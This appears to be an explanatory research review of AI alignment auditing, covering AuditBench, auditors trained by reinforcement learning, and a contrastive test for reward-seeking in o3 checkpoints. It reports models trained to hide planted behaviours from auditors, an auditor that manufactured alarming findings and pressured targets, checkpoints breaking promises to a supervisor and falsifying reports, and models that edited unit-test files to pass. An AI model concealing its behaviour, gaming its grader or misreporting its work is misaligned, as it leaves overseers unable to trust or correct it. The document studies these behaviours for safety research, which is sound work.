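Testing auditing methods on one model can't show which work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in some models with conversations that demonstrate it and in others with documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, some through SFT on answers that revealed nothing and others through Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and so also pushes the model away from confessions.

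Before this second stage, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each target and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a helper model to write many fragments of plain text, which the target continued outside the chat format.

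The auditor's success rate, averaged across all tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and trained not to confess using SFT, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on demonstrations and with KTO. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools lowered the success rate compared with conversation alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read the model's activations, including SAEs, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it on both groups trained with KTO.

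The model in Anthropic's game had also learned its biases from documents, so the methods that worked there may do much worse on a behaviour learned from examples. On the other hand, three of the human teams had relied on training data, which none of the tools gave the auditor.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an auditor can miss the answer even when it has the evidence. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor could ask the target to continue plain text, it never did. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and one tool returned summaries that described this directly, but the auditor mistook the behavior for sycophancy.

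### Auditors that learned to raise false alarms

Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones suits a benchmark where every model has something to find, but in real use most suspicions may be false. If 2% of checkpoints had a hidden trait, and an auditor detected 70% of these but also raised an alarm on 10% of the others, only one alarm in eight would be correct.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models. The first reward scored how concerning the auditor's findings were, and the targets were production models. The second was a yes-or-no reward on targets whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established. With the first reward, it also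 learned to pressure its targets into confessions.

Rosu and Wang then based the reward on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward was harder to exploit, but they also had to include targets without planted behaviours to keep false alarms rare. In the best version, these targets made up half of each training batch. That version scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. A larger share of its investigations were controlled experiments, in which it varied the scenario and compared the target's responses.

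The auditor's training also carried over to AuditBench's models, although it had practised on behaviours written into a prompt. Rosu and Wang's summary doesn't separate the results by type of training, so it is unclear how much the auditor improved on the hardest group.

### A habit or an attempt to please the grader

A model may mention goblins out of habit, because training made the word more likely, or because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards and supply it. The answers can look identical in training, but if the grader's preferences changed, a model with the habit would keep mentioning goblins, while one trying to please the grader would follow the new preference. Removing creature words from the data may fix the habit, but a model that follows its grader could still adopt whatever the next reward favours.

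*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes Apollo Research and OpenAI's test for distinguishing the two, which vigji tried to reproduce with Olmo 3. The researchers define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they fine-tune the model on synthetic documents, as Marks and colleagues did. They avoid putting the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise it as a test. When they tried putting it in the prompt for GPT-5.5, the model recognised the test and wrote code in the style the users preferred.

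Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to show whom it is trying to please. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that the grader likes it may have inferred that users like it too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style after reading that EU law required it, reasoning that the leadership must support the law.

The researchers therefore train two copies of a model on opposite claims. In one test, copy A learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer loops. Copy B learns the reverse. The measure is

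grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy A − rate of comprehensions in copy B

If copy A uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and copy B in 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero if the model used comprehensions purely out of habit, and negative if it followed users' preferences over the grader's. For most comparisons, the researchers use the difference in log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

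They matched the two sets of documents in length and tone. The documents described only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond. They also tested preferences about quotation marks and error handling, and replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Comparisons without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, show whether a model has simply become more responsive to any authority.

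To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Changes in the gap from one version of a model to another are therefore more reliable than the gap's absolute size.

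### What the test found in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew between the first and last checkpoints, no matter which party they compared with the grader. Comparisons without the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

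They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

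The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect. The documents described situations similar to this test, which may have made them easier to apply, but the gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one on a second task, which involved falsifying reports.

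The researchers also tested two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. For the comprehension test on short tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues point out that cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately, since a model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader rewards.

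The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. Null results are also hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the test worked reliably. vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3, which may mean that Olmo is different or that the model did not adopt the new beliefs.

OpenAI has not reported using this test on the goblins. It could train one copy of GPT-5.4 to believe that the grader likes creature metaphors and users dislike them, and another to believe the reverse. If both copies mentioned goblins equally often, habit would be the better explanation.

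### How planted biases differ from accidental ones

The planted biases in Anthropic's game were unusually easy to find in one respect, because the training data described them in plain words. One in seven documents containing the phrase "reward hack" came from the invented set. An accidental preference usually has no such description. A search of OpenAI's data could find mentions of goblins, but no document explaining that the Nerdy reward favoured them.

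The reward was artificial too. Marks and colleagues did not use a real reward model because real ones penalise the planted behaviours, and longer training made the answers increasingly incoherent. Accidental biases survive in a real reward model partly because they tend to accompany good answers, as length and formatting do. This makes them harder to classify as faults than a planted behaviour such as adding chocolate to a lasagna.

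Planted biases can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Marks et al. and Sheshadri et al. trained their models to conceal what they had learned, whereas ChatGPT mentioned goblins openly. Low success rates on models trained to conceal a bias are therefore weak evidence of how likely auditors are to notice an ordinary verbal habit. They are more relevant to a model that has learned to hide a behaviour because its graders penalise admitting it.

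Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces in a model's activations than a habit that emerges gradually from many sources. Redwood's models are closer to a natural case because nobody showed them how to cheat. They were rewarded for any solution that passed the unit tests, and they learned to edit the test files. The o3 checkpoints are closer still, since OpenAI did not set out to make them favour the grader. But there is no known answer to check the o3 result against, so confidence in it depends on how well the test worked on models with planted preferences.
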